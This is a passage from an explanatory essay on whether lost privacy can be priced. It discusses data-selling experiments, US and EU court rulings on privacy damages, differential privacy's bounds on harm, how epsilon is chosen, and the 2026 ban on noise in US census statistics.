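Some objections are hard to place on either side of this line. Wu (2025), in *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, gave 1,188 people a 50-item personality test and offered to buy their scores, with their names attached, for a real stranger to see. Participants could accept any of five prices, from one cent to $2.99. With one recipient, 21% refused every price, and with thirty recipients, 29% did. When participants were told that a single recipient could resell the scores, between 39% and 42% refused every price. Those still willing to sell asked for 39 cents more if the scores could be resold, but only 10 cents more if thirty people would receive them.

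So people were more put off by one person who could profit from their data than by thirty who could only look at it. Wu got much the same result when the resale buyer was another participant, which makes it unlikely that people were only afraid of a sinister third party. They seem to have minded somebody else trading data about their personality. However, refusing $2.99 does not show that they would have refused $50. In each person's first choice, before they had anything to compare it with, the prospect of resale already made them more likely to refuse, but those who sold did not ask for more money. People asked for higher prices only after they had seen the alternatives.

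### Refusing to answer

All these experimenters wanted a price and treated a refusal mainly as a very high one, whereas Nielsen studied the refusals themselves. In the first of two experiments, 741 American adults read about John, who runs a website for buying and selling car parts. A firm offers to buy either his users' data or some unused paper, at a typical market price of $5 or $25 a unit. Participants either said what John should charge or said that the sale should not take place. About 8% rejected the sale of paper. For data, 42.5% rejected the sale when the market price was $5 and 37.0% when it was $25, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who named a price mostly stayed near the market price for paper but tended to go above it for data. Telling participants that John could share the proceeds with his users did not persuade the objectors.

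People didn't seem to object only because John was selling something that wasn't his. In the second experiment, with 716 adults, John was sometimes a user of the site who was offered something for his own data. In every version, more than 40% of participants said he should refuse, and they were more likely to say so when the data was his own. Offering film vouchers instead of cash made little difference.

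Nielsen concludes that selling personal data is taboo. This is probably true of many of these people, and it would help explain Winegar and Sunstein's $80, which may be partly a protest. But the second experiment asked whether John should take an offer, not what he should charge, so someone might advise him to refuse $25 just because it is not much money. Nielsen's best evidence against this explanation is that the market price had no clear effect on refusals in the first experiment. However, both prices were low, and nobody tested a high one such as $2,000.

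In an earlier working paper, Nielsen asked people to judge a medical executive who could sell patients' records to pay for a child's life-saving operation. On average, they thought selling the records was about as fair as refusing. This suggests that people will consider trading privacy for something they value just as much, as research on taboos would predict.

The experiments are good evidence that people price their privacy inconsistently and that many dislike being asked to price it. They do not show that privacy and money have no common measure. Consistent prices would not have shown that a common measure exists either, because people can get used to a going rate for almost anything.

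### The American test: is the harm concrete?

Unlike Nielsen's participants, who could decline to name a sum, a judge deciding a damages claim has to set one, because even dismissing the claim sets it at zero.

In the United States, the first obstacle is getting into court. The leading case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, reached the Supreme Court in 2021. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold lenders a service that compared only customers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car, the dealer saw a warning that his name matched the list and refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car instead. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar false warnings in their files. The jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages, within the $100 to $1,000 range set by Congress, and $6,353.08 in punitive damages,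 which an appeals court later reduced.

The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that only people with a concrete harm can sue for damages in a federal court, even if a company has broken a law that Congress passed to protect them. A concrete harm need not be physical or financial, but it must closely resemble a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. The majority gave damage to reputation, disclosure of private information and intrusion upon seclusion as examples. TransUnion had sent the warnings about 1,853 people to possible lenders, which the Court found close enough to defamation. The warnings about the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files during the period at issue, which Justice Kavanaugh compared to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer. The risk that TransUnion might send those warnings later could justify a court order to prevent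 it, but not damages. The Court left open whether distress from knowing about such a risk would count as a concrete harm.

A federal appeals court applied the test to online tracking in *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025). Microsoft's software had recorded a woman's clicks and mouse movements on a pet-supply website. The judges thought this was more like a shop assistant watching customers than any traditional invasion of privacy, so she could not sue.

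Courts use the test to sort harms by their resemblance to older ones, not to measure them. The jury in *TransUnion* had not measured them either. It gave the man who couldn't buy a car $984.22, the same amount it gave each person whose file no lender had seen.

### The European test: is there damage at all?

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to compensation for "material or non-material damage" when someone breaks its rules. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets the law, and national courts set the amounts.

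The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) first ruled on compensation for non-material harm under the GDPR in *Österreichische Post* (2023). The Austrian postal company had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings from social and demographic data, so that it could sell addresses to advertisers. It inferred that one man had a strong affinity with a certain party. The company never shared this inference, but he was offended and asked for €1,000 for his upset, loss of confidence and feeling of exposure. The Austrian courts ordered the company to stop but refused him the money because Austrian law required the harm to reach a certain level of seriousness. The CJEU held that a claimant must have suffered damage, beyond the breach of the GDPR itself, but that the damage does not have to reach any threshold of seriousness.

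Like the 6,332 Americans, he had an unwelcome label in a company's file that no outsider had seen. Their claim failed because nobody had sent the label out, but his could succeed if he proved that the label had upset him. Neither court said how much money such distress is worth, and a commentator in EU Law Live agreed with critics that the CJEU could have defined non-material damage much more clearly.

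Later rulings clarified when fear of misuse counts as damage. In December 2023 the CJEU considered a cyberattack on the Bulgarian tax agency that had exposed the data of more than six million people. One of them sought about €510 because she feared that criminals would use her data. The court held that fear of future misuse can be damage in itself if the national court finds the fear well founded. A month later it limited this principle in a case against the electronics chain MediaMarktSaturn. An employee had handed a customer's contract, which included his income and bank details, to a man who had jumped the queue, and got it back within half an hour. The court held that if nobody had read the papers, the risk was purely hypothetical and the customer's fear did not entitle him to compensation.

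In *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG*, the CJEU considered whether ordinary bad feelings count as damage. A man had applied for a job at a German bank, and an employee accidentally sent a message about his salary demands to a former colleague of his. He felt humiliated and worried that word would spread in the industry. One court awarded him €1,000, but the next awarded him nothing because he had not proved any specific harm and humiliation did not count. The CJEU ruled in September 2025 that negative feelings such as fear or annoyance can count as damage, but claimants must prove that they have these feelings and that the breach caused them, as the law firm Reed Smith explains in *ECJ tightens rules on GDPR injunctions and damages*.

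In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had gone further, holding that losing control of one's data, even briefly, is damage in itself, even if nobody misuses the data and the person suffers no further consequence. Strangers had exploited Facebook's contact-import feature to match phone numbers with profiles, and in 2021 data on about 533 million users appeared online. One German user asked for at least €1,000. A regional court awarded €250, and an appeals court then awarded nothing. The Federal Court sent the case back and indicated that about €100 would be acceptable for loss of control alone, with more for anyone who proved psychological effects.

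The Federal Court thus agreed with Citron and Solove rather than Calo about loss of control. But it has not treated every nuisance as a loss of control. In January 2025 it rejected a man's claim for €500 over a single unwanted marketing email.

### Do the awards measure anything?

Officially, European courts base awards for lost privacy on the size of the loss. German law has traditionally also used damages for non-material harm to give the victim what it calls satisfaction. The wrongdoer owes the victim something for the wrong itself, and owes more if the fault was grave. In the *Quirin* case, German judges asked whether they could take fault into account under the GDPR. They could not, because compensation under the GDPR serves only to make good the harm.

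It is hard to see how anyone arrives at the sums on that basis. Bird & Bird, in *The CJEU finds that mere breach of GDPR is not sufficient*, lists an award of €100 to somebody whose IP address a website had sent to the United States, and one of €2,500 for account and financial data lost in a breach. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay a German man €400 for the same kind of IP address transfer. The €100 and €400 are probably just round numbers that seemed modest but not insulting, rather than measures of how worried each claimant was. As with the experiments, the ranking is more believable than the amounts, since most people would rather lose an IP address than their bank details.

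The Federal Court suggested a method in the Facebook case. Judges should consider how sensitive the data was, how many people could see it, for how long, and whether the person could regain control. Where regaining control takes only reasonable effort, they can use that effort as a guide, which for a leaked phone number means the trouble of getting a new one. This measures the effort of repair. The counselling client could also get a new number, but she can't change her past, so the method gives no figure for the part of her loss that matters most.

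Judges have the same difficulty pricing pain, and courts have long awarded money for broken legs without assuming that anyone would accept a broken leg for that amount. Conventional amounts at least treat similar victims alike, and they can add up to a deterrent even if they don't match what each victim lost. At €100 each, the roughly six million Germans in the Facebook data would be owed €600 million.

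An October 2024 CJEU ruling also suggests that the awards are closer to acknowledgement than to a price. A consumer agency had imitated a Latvian journalist in a video without his consent, and the Latvian appeals court ordered it to apologise but not to pay. The CJEU held that an apology can be sufficient compensation, especially where nothing can restore the earlier situation, as long as it makes up for the damage in full. If an apology can do that, at least some of what the victim is owed is not money.

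Besides awarding compensation, courts order companies to stop. Compensation therefore differs from a price, which entitles the person who pays it to the thing bought. The Austrian postal company could not have kept its guess about the man's politics by paying him his €1,000. In *Quirin*, the CJEU held that an order against repeating the disclosure could not reduce or replace compensation. The bank might owe the applicant money for telling his former colleague about his salary demands, but no payment would give it the right to tell another person.

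## Does the guarantee depend on harms having a price?

Experiments and courts have not found a stable price for lost privacy, but differential privacy mostly does not need one. It limits how much the counselling client's record can change the probability that something happens to her. That limit holds however bad the event would be, and whether or not the harm has a price.

However, the argument is of little help to someone who considers a harm infinitely bad, and it does not apply to harms she suffers from sources other than the published report.

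### From a report to what happens next

Take the event that the woman's family finds out what she told the service. Many different reports could lead to it. For each possible report r, multiply the chance that the service publishes r by the chance that the family finds out once r is public, then add up the results:

Pr[family finds out, with her record] = Σ Pr[family finds out | r] · Pr[M(x) = r]

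Here x is again the dataset with her record, y is the one without it, and δ is zero for now. By the definition of differential privacy, Pr[M(x) = r] is at most e^ε · Pr[M(y) = r] for every report. The factor e^ε is the same each time, so it comes out of the sum:

Pr[family finds out, with her record] ≤ e^ε · Pr[family finds out, without her record]

Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014) derive the bound this way in *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon*. The bound is the post-processing property applied on a large scale, with the family, the neighbours and the search engines together forming one complicated procedure that turns a report into consequences.

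Suppose the service publishes only the number of clients whose partners hurt them, with Laplace noise at ε = 1, rounded to a whole number. There are 41 such clients besides the woman. Suppose also that her family has a 3.3 in 1,000 chance of finding out if the published number is 42 or more, and no chance otherwise. Without her record, the published number is 42 or more about 30% of the time, so the family's chance of finding out is 1 in 1,000. With her record, this happens about 70% of the time, so the chance is 2.3 in 1,000, which is below the bound of 2.7 in 1,000.

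The calculation would be the same for her employer or her former partner, with a different figure in place of 3.3, and it wouldn't require knowing how much she would mind.

### Expected utility

To deal with all her possible futures at once, Dwork and Roth use a utility function u, which assigns each future a a number that is higher the more she prefers it. Her expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. The derivation is nearly the same as before:

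E[u, with her record] = Σ u(a) · Pr[a, with her record] ≤ Σ u(a) · e^ε · Pr[a, without her record] = e^ε · E[u, without her record]

Swapping the two datasets shows that her expected utility also cannot fall below e^(−ε) times what it would have been. The service doesn't need to know her utility function, and the same bound holds for every other client, whatever they care about. Ghosh and Roth (2010), in *Selling Privacy at Auction*, describe this as a guarantee for "arbitrary, unknown utility functions". Their examples of unwelcome events are phone calls during dinner and a refusal of health insurance, and only the refusal has an obvious cost in money.

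The utilities do have to be zero or more, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. But Kohli and Tschantz (2023), in *Using Participants' Utility Functions to Compare Versions of Differential Privacy*, point out that the zero on a utility scale is arbitrary, like 0°C. Suppose the woman assigns 1 to a future in which her family never finds out and −999 to one in which they do. If their chance of finding out is 1 in 1,000, her expected utility is zero, and multiplying it by e^ε still gives zero. If her record raises the chance to 2 in 1,000, her expected utility falls to −1, so the bound fails. Adding 999 to both utilities doesn't change her preferences, but her expected utility then falls from 999 to 998, and the bound holds.

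Kohli and Tschantz therefore limit the difference in expected utility instead of the ratio. With δ = 0, her record can change her expected utility by at most (e^ε − 1) times the gap between her best and worst outcomes. That is 10.5% of the gap at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1 it is 172%, which has no effect because her expected utility can't change by more than the whole gap. The tightest possible limit is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) times the gap, which is 5% at ε = 0.1 and 46% at ε = 1.

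For rare harms, the ratio is more useful, with outcomes measured as losses, as Hsu and colleagues measure them. A loss is zero if nothing bad happens and positive otherwise, so including her record can raise her expected loss by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose the only harm is that her family finds out, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,000 if her record is left out. At ε = 1, including her record then adds at most 0.17% of the gap to her expected loss, rather than 46%. Hsu and colleagues express losses in dollars because they want to calculate what to pay participants, but the inequality is the same in any unit.

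### "Very utilitarian"

Dwork and Roth call this "a very utilitarian definition of privacy". They mean that privacy depends on how much taking part changes the probability of harm, since that is all the woman controls when she decides whether to let the service use her data. In moral philosophy, a utilitarian usually wants to maximise everyone's total welfare. Abowd and Schmutte (2018) use the word in that sense in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, where a statistical agency chooses ε to maximise social welfare. Dwork and Roth's bound applies to each client separately, without adding up welfare or weighing one client's losses against other people's gains.

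Looking only at consequences has an odd result, which Hsu and colleagues illustrate with a man called John Doe. An insurer might conclude from a medical study that he has cancer, even though he took no part in it. His premiums could then rise although the insurer learned nothing from his data. The guarantee concerns the chance of the higher premium, not whether the insurer discovered a true secret. This focus on consequences seems right for many of the woman's losses too. If the report convinced her mother of something that never happened, their relationship could suffer just as badly.

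Differential privacy can also be derived from preferences, again without money. *Persuasive Privacy* (Bon, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a sender publishes something about a dataset and a receiver then acts on it. The sender scores each action by how much privacy it leaves. For instance, the score might be 0 if the receiver correctly places a secret number within a narrow range and 1 otherwise. The sender prepares for the worst case, a receiver who wants the lowest score. Differential privacy with δ = 0 is a special case of this game. However, the sender is the organisation that holds the data, so a client's own preferences matter only if the organisation adopts them.

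### The counselling case in numbers

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the woman's family finds out even if the service leaves her record out of the counts, because a friend might talk or a cousin might see her leaving the building. The table shows how high that chance can go if the service includes her record.

| ε | Highest chance that her family finds out |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 in 1,000 |
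| 1 | 2.7 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 148 in 1,000 |
| 8 | 999.7 in 1,000 |

The last row needs a different calculation, because multiplying 1 in 1,000 by e^8 gives 2,981 in 1,000, which is not a probability. Hsu and colleagues show that applying the inequality to the opposite event still gives a limit. Without her record, the chance that her family does not find out is 0.999. With her record, it must be at least 0.999 · e^(−8), or about 0.000335. So at ε = 8 the definition guarantees about a 1 in 3,000 chance that her family does not find out.

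A procedure could really be almost that bad. Suppose the service's questionnaire has eleven yes-or-no questions, so there are 2,048 possible sets of answers. If the woman is in the data, the procedure publishes her exact answers 99% of the time and some other set the rest of the time. If she isn't, it publishes a set at random. Her record makes her own answers about 2,028 times as likely to appear and every other set about 100 times less likely. Both factors are below e^8, so the procedure satisfies differential privacy at ε = 8. (Hsu and colleagues' version has a million possible records and needs an ε of about 14.)

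The value of ε doesn't rule this out, although no sensible service would do it and an ordinary noisy count does not single anyone out. The US Census Bureau used an ε of 19.61 for the 2020 census, and Judson and Feigenbaum calculate in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) that the corresponding factor is over three hundred million. They add that the Bureau's use of differential privacy almost certainly improved privacy, but most of the evidence for that must come from outside the inequality.

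The starting probability also matters. If the woman's mother already half suspects, so that the chance without her record is 20%, then at ε = 1 it could rise to 54%. The factor is still 2.7, but her risk rises by 34 percentage points instead of 0.17. The guarantee can therefore allow a larger absolute increase in risk for people whose secrets are already more likely to come out.

### Losses she cannot rank

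A single utility function implies that the woman can compare any two futures, and Kohli and Tschantz assume that she can. But she may be unable to say whether losing her mother's trust would be better than, worse than or as bad as losing her job. If Raz is right about incomparable values, there may be no answer for her to find, however hard she thinks.

Decision theorists can represent such gaps with a set of utility functions. In the woman's case, her mother's trust might count ten times as much as her job in one function and a tenth as much in another. She prefers one future to another only if every function ranks it higher, and has no preference when the rankings differ. Dwork and Roth's theorem holds for any non-negative utility function, so it holds for every one in her set.

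People who believe that some values are incommensurable might object that each utility function still puts trust and jobs on a common scale. They can instead state the guarantee in terms of the probabilities of events, which doesn't require comparing the two losses. The chance that her mother stops trusting her rises by a factor of at most e^ε. The same bound applies to the chance that she loses her job and to the chance that at least one of these things happens.

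The guarantee does not depend on stable prices either. The factor e^ε is the same whether a person values her privacy by what she would pay for it or by what she would accept to give it up.

Dwork and Roth's conclusion about her decision may not hold, however. They say that she should be "almost indifferent" to taking part, as far as future harm is concerned, so altruism or a payment may be enough to persuade her. If she has a single utility function and ε is small, a modest benefit could easily outweigh the extra risk. If she has several utility functions, the benefit must outweigh the risk under every one of them before she prefers to take part. Even if she knows that the added risk is tiny, she can still have no answer to whether it is worth taking, and offering her another $100 might not settle the matter, as in the small-improvement argument.

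### Infinite harms and absolute priorities

If the woman considers it infinitely bad for her family to find out, then in ordinary arithmetic her expected harm is infinite at any probability above zero, whether 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. Multiplying infinity by e^ε still gives infinity, so the bound holds for every ε and gives her no reason to prefer a small one.

Kohli and Tschantz make more progress with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes. A 1.1 in 1,000 chance of an infinite loss is then 1.1 times as bad as a 1 in 1,000 chance, as expected, but the difference between the two is still infinite. In one of their examples, a person suffers an infinite loss if a noisy total reaches a certain threshold. Taking part raises the true total, which makes the loss more likely however much noise there is, and no finite payment could make up for the increase. The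 limit on the probability still holds, but it isn't enough to convince someone with these preferences to take part.

A person could also give one harm absolute priority without calling it infinite. Suppose the woman always chooses whatever makes her family least likely to find out, and considers everything else only to break ties. She would reject an increase from 1 in 1,000 to 1.0001 in 1,000, no matter how many women the published counts might help. The guarantee alone can't satisfy her at any ε above zero, because it allows some increase. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) observe in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* that no information flows from her record to the output when ε = 0. That would satisfy her, but it would make the counts worthless.

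Harms that would be impossible without her record are an exception. Kohli and Tschantz imagine a judge who sentences a man to death only if a published statistic makes it absolutely certain that he is a political dissident. With δ = 0, any output that is possible with the man's true answer is also possible with the opposite answer, so the judge might become almost certain but never completely certain. The man can therefore safely take part at any finite ε, even if he thinks his death would be infinitely bad. The woman can't rely on this exception, because families seldom wait until they are certain before they act.

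### What δ changes

If δ is above zero, even the man facing that judge has a reason to refuse, because something that was impossible without his record can now happen with probability δ. He would not accept any chance of execution, even one in a million.

For the woman's family, the effect on the probability is slight. With ε = 0.1 and δ of one in a million, the limit rises from about 1.105 in 1,000 to 1.106 in 1,000. The effect on expected cost is harder to judge. Hsu and colleagues prove that

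E[cost, with her record] ≤ e^ε · E[cost, without her record] + δW

where W is the cost of the worst possible outcome. The extra term is needed because the whole allowance δ might fall on that outcome. If things could get worse without limit, there is no W, and therefore no limit on her expected cost. When δ is zero, by contrast, her expected cost has a limit even if the possible harms do not, as long as it would be finite without her record.

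The guarantee comes closest to needing a price when δ is positive. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, the service can promise, without knowing how bad any outcome would be, that her expected harm will rise by at most 10.5%. Once δ is positive, the percentage also depends on how W compares with the expected harm she faces anyway. If the only harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening without her record, a δ of one in a million adds at most another 0.1%. If the chance is one in a million, the same δ could double her expected harm. Someone has to judge how bad the worst outcome is compared with the risks she faces anyway, but this comparison does not have to be in money.

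### Wrongs that do not depend on the odds

On both Allen's and Powell's views, the analyst who reads the woman's file out of curiosity wrongs her even if nothing comes of it. Similarly, if the service promised to leave her out of its statistics and then included her, it broke its promise whether it chose ε = 1 or ε = 0.01, although the smaller ε would make bad consequences less likely.

Some people may also think it wrong to take any risk with a secret without permission. Taken strictly, this view would forbid a counsellor to keep notes without permission, since any file can leak. A more plausible version is that a small risk is a smaller wrong, but the service should still ask. A small ε makes the request more reasonable, but it doesn't substitute for the woman's consent.

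### The condition in the derivation

The derivation at the start of this section used the same value of Pr[family finds out | r] whether or not the woman's record was in the data. This assumes that, once the report is fixed, her family's chance of finding out does not depend on whether she took part. Hsu and colleagues require that the event cannot "observe" her participation. Dwork and Roth build the same condition into their theorem by using one function from outputs to future events, whether or not her record is included.

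Tschantz and colleagues explain the condition in terms of causes. Differential privacy limits what medical researchers call relative risk, the ratio of the chance of an outcome with a treatment to the chance without it. Here the treatment is a change to one person's entry in the data. In their model, the entry goes straight into the algorithm and has "no other effects". Whether that is true of the counselling service depends on how its office works as well as its mathematics.

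Suppose the service writes to every client whose record it used, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the woman's mother opens the letter. At ε = 0.1, the report alone could raise the family's chance of finding out to at most 1.1 in 1,000. With the letter, the chance could be about 11 in 1,000. Adding more noise to the counts would not reduce the risk from the letter, because the mother learns nothing from the counts.

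The condition can also fail in less obvious ways. Hsu and colleagues imagine a study whose participants are either all cancer patients or all healthy. An adversary doesn't know which, but knows that John Doe took part. Even a noisy count of cancer cases will show which group it was, and so whether Doe has cancer. If the adversary can tell whether Doe took part, the guarantee does not cover this harm, because the same count would not have led to the same conclusion about him had he stayed out. If the adversary would have believed that Doe took part even if he hadn't, the guarantee does cover the harm, because the same count would have led to the same conclusion.

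Distress at having taken part also breaks the condition. Suppose the woman has a 90% chance of lying awake if she knows that her history is in the table, and a 5% chance if she knows that it isn't. These chances don't depend on the number the service publishes, so taking part makes her 18 times as likely to lie awake whatever the value of ε, even 0.

The guarantee covers losses that come about only through the report, including feelings such as distress, whether or not they have a price. If the woman's mother reads the report, guesses the truth and stops calling, the guarantee limits the probability of the woman's grief in the same way as the probability of losing her job. A $20 taxi fare to the office to sign a consent form has an exact price, but differential privacy does nothing to limit it, because she pays it for taking part and not because of anything in the report. Her own reaction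 to the report can be covered or not. It is not covered if, for example, the published number is 42 and she feels exposed because she knows that she is one of the women it counts, but would not have felt that way about the same number if the service had left her out.

Dwork and Roth recognise that people may value privacy itself, and later in their book they define a person's utility as the value of the outcome minus a privacy cost. This cost can depend on the mechanism as well as on what it publishes. In the most cautious model they discuss, it is at most εv, where v is a fixed number for each person. They consider this upper limit well motivated but see little reason to think that the cost equals εv. The model suits someone who worries about what others might do with the output, because that risk shrinks with ε, but not a woman who hates being in the table at all. Her cost stays the same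 as ε approaches zero, so εv eventually falls below it, however large v is.

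## How can epsilon be chosen when the harm has no price?

Differential privacy limits how much likelier a harm can become at every ε, so the counselling service cannot choose ε from the existence of a limit alone. The service has to decide how much accuracy to give up for more protection. Economists usually settle such questions by valuing both sides in money, which requires prices that the guarantee itself does not need.

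### Paying participants for the risk

Hsu and colleagues imagine an analyst who has to pay people to join a study. Let E be a person's expected harm from the study, in dollars, if she stays out of it. Joining can multiply this by at most e^ε, so the increase is at most (e^ε − 1)E, and she will join if the analyst pays her that much. With N participants and a budget of B, he needs

(e^ε − 1) · E · N ≤ B

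He also needs an accurate answer. Suppose he wants to know what share of a population has some trait, and will accept a 5% chance of being wrong by more than five percentage points. He could go wrong because his sample is unrepresentative or because the noise happens to be large. Hsu and colleagues show that the chance of too big an error is at most

2e^(−NT²/12) + e^(−TNε/2)

where T is the error he can tolerate, here 0.05. With 20,000 participants and ε = 0.0083, this comes to about 4.7%, which is good enough.

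Suppose the participants are students who fear that an employer will see their grades, and the budget is $30,000. Hsu and colleagues put the loss at $12,500 and its probability at 1 in 1,000 for a student who stays out, so E is $12.50. At ε = 0.0083, the analyst owes each student about 10 cents, or $2,100 in total. The budget would cover any ε up to about 0.11. Smokers who fear higher insurance premiums stand to lose $1,274, and there is a 20% chance that the insurer will find out even if they stay out, so E is $254.80. The analyst would owe them about $43,000 for the same study, and no other combination of ε and N fits the budget.

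By this calculation, adding noise can even save money. Hsu and colleagues compare two studies of film ratings, one of which adds no noise and so needs only 115 people. They assume that each person in that study has a 1 in 500 chance of an exposure that costs them $2,500, which makes the total compensation $575. The differentially private study needs 20,000 people, but its total compensation is only about $40. Neither figure includes payment for participants' time, which would favour the smaller study.

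### What is left without a price

Hsu and colleagues admit that there is "no totally rigorous way" to work out E. In another example, they consider people with anonymous social media accounts, some of whom may be dissidents. They value exposure at $100,000 and put its probability at 1 in 100,000, so E is $1, far less than for the smokers. Later they raise the worst outcome to $1 million but leave E at $1. Nobody can say whether $100,000 or $1 million is right for someone who might go to prison, but the formula gives an ε for either figure.

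Part of the method works without dollars. When an organisation already holds the data and has nobody to pay, Hsu and colleagues replace the budget with a cap on the harm added to each person. If the cap is C, then

ε ≤ ln(1 + C/E)

With a cap C of $10 and an E of $12.50, ε can be at most 0.59. Only the ratio of C to E matters, so the unit makes no difference. A service that would accept an 80% increase in the chance that a client's family finds out gets the same limit. But the service still has to decide how large an increase to accept, and the formula doesn't help with that.

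Compensation does need a price. If the service paid clients to be counted, a woman who would not sell her history for any sum would stay out, and so might others like her. The counts would miss many of the women who most fear exposure. Hsu and colleagues try to avoid this bias by paying everyone enough for the person with the highest E, but that works only if everyone's E is finite.

### Epsilon as a social choice

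Dwork called choosing ε a "social question" in an early survey of the field. Abowd and Schmutte treat the choice as a problem of allocating resources. A statistical agency publishes one set of tables at one ε, so its accuracy and its privacy protection are both public goods, which everyone shares. The mathematics of differential privacy determines how much accuracy the agency can get at each ε. Abowd and Schmutte advise it to increase ε until a little more accuracy would be worth no more to society than the privacy lost to gain it.

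A simple version of the calculation shows how much the best ε depends on the valuations. The average error of a noisy count is 1/ε. Suppose each unit of error costs society a dollars, and each unit of ε costs b dollars in lost privacy. The total cost, a/ε + bε, is lowest when ε = √(a/b). If the agency quadruples its estimate of b, the best ε falls by half. The shoppers in the gift-card experiment valued anonymity 5.5 times as highly if they started out with it, which would change ε by a factor of 2.3. The sixteenfold gap that Winegar and Sunstein found would change it by a factor of four. The square root reduces the effect of these gaps, but the difference between ε = 1 and ε = 4 is still large. Abowd and Schmutte say that further progress requires a better understanding of what people would pay for privacy and for accuracy.

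The method also adds up everyone's gains and losses, which would be a problem even with better surveys. If enough readers each gain a little from a more accurate table, their gains can outweigh a disaster for one woman.

### Letting people choose their own ε

In the local model, each person could choose how much noise to add to her own data, so nobody would have to choose for everyone. Bassily, Donahue and colleagues (2026) model this choice in *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels*. Each person decides whether to join a group that pools its data, and how much noise to add to her own. Only members benefit from the resulting estimate. A group is stable if nobody could do better by changing her own decision. They compare the best stable group with what a planner would arrange for everyone's benefit.

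The stable groups do much worse, in both accuracy and total welfare. People add too much noise because each member gets the full benefit of her own noise but shares the loss of accuracy with the whole group. Large groups either fail to form or produce poor estimates. A compromise works far better, in which a central designer sets one ε for everyone and people decide only whether to join. The result is within a constant factor of the planner's, however many people there are.

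Unlike the finding about accuracy, the finding about welfare relies on a common unit, because the model adds the harm from lost privacy to the harm from errors. The compromise also suits someone whose privacy has no price, since she can stay out without naming one. But a central decision-maker still has to choose ε for those who join.

### Who notices the loss?

*Between Privacy and Utility* (Seeman and Susser, 2024) argues that those at the centre are likely to favour accuracy, and calls this the allocation problem. The counselling service can tell its funders exactly how much a smaller ε would increase the errors in its counts, but it can't tell its clients nearly as much about their risk of exposure, because that risk depends on facts that ε leaves out. For example, at the same ε, a count of people with a disease reveals more about each of them if it covers a room than if it covers a country.

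Organisations often choose ε by "fitness for use". They list the tasks the data must support, then look for the smallest ε that makes those tasks possible. This sets a minimum for ε but no maximum, and if the data is too noisy for some task, they usually raise ε, which weakens privacy.

Publication doesn't correct the imbalance, because the harm from too large an ε is harder to trace than the error from too small an ε. The funders will notice a count of −3 clients and complain, but if the woman's mother stops calling, the woman may never know whether the report had anything to do with it.

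### The 2020 census and the ban on noise

Seeman and Susser cite the 2020 US census as an example of fitness for use. The Census Bureau's demonstration data in April 2021 had a total ε of 12.2. After data users asked for more accuracy, the Bureau raised it to 19.61 for the redistricting data, which states use to draw electoral districts. Judson and Feigenbaum observe that the loudest critics did not object to giving up some accuracy for privacy, but thought the Bureau had given up far too much.

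The Bureau had to divide the total ε of 19.61 among many tables and levels of geography, so any one figure for a small area got only a small share. The noise could therefore be a nuisance to demographers, and people complained about it, even though ε was so large that the total guarantee was very weak.

In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, banned the Bureau from adding noise to its statistics. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) tells the Bureau to protect people by coarsening its statistics, for instance by rounding them or grouping ages into ranges, and to withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers synthetic data and the swapping of records between places. The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026) reports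 that the Bureau's leaders believe it covers formally private methods too. The order does not affect the published 2020 data. The Bureau plans to release a demonstration in mid-2027 of its new methods for 2030.

The order was still in force in late 2026. Coarsening and withholding involve no randomness, so neither can make useful statistics differentially private. If the policy stands, the 2030 census will have no ε.

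The department gives accuracy as its primary objective, but data users gain nothing from tables that aren't published. Beth Jarosz of Georgetown University told NPR that neighbourhood data was at risk and that figures for rural communities might be unpublishable (Aspen Public Radio, 2026). The Bureau has already indefinitely delayed one year's results from its American Community Survey, according to Quinterno (2026), who coordinates North Carolina's state data center. Privacy may suffer as well. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, say that the order moves the Bureau closer to its standards for the 1980 census, which the Bureau has called insufficient.

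The allocation problem explains part of this history. Data users could see the noise and objected to it, and they got first a larger ε and then no noise. However, many of the people now protesting are also data users, who expect to lose more from missing tables than they did from noisy ones. The people in the data had no say, because the department did not invite public comment before the order took effect (Georgetown CCF, *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research*, 2026). Some of them may soon have more to lose, because the White House budget office is reviewing a proposal to ask about citizenship in 2030, as Hardy told a panel at Harvard in October (*Counted*, 2026).

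### Is ε harder to interpret than the alternatives?

Cyffers (2025) argues in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that complaints about ε mislead decision-makers into choosing unsafe methods. She says the hard part is estimating privacy risks in context, which any rigorous method has to do. Older methods avoid the question of ε but can fail unexpectedly. For example, k-anonymity requires every published record to match at least k − 1 others on the details that could identify someone, but two releases from the same data can each meet this condition and still single a person out when combined. With differential privacy, the ε's of separate releases add up in a known way, so the total privacy loss can be bounded.

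Cyffers also points out that ε has a plain statistical meaning. Suppose someone uses the report to test whether a woman's record is in the data, and the test wrongly flags 5% of women whose records are absent. With δ = 0, the test can correctly flag at most e^ε times 5% of women whose records are present, which is 5.5% at ε = 0.1 and 13.6% at ε = 1. At ε = 3 this limit reaches 100%, so it no longer restricts the test.

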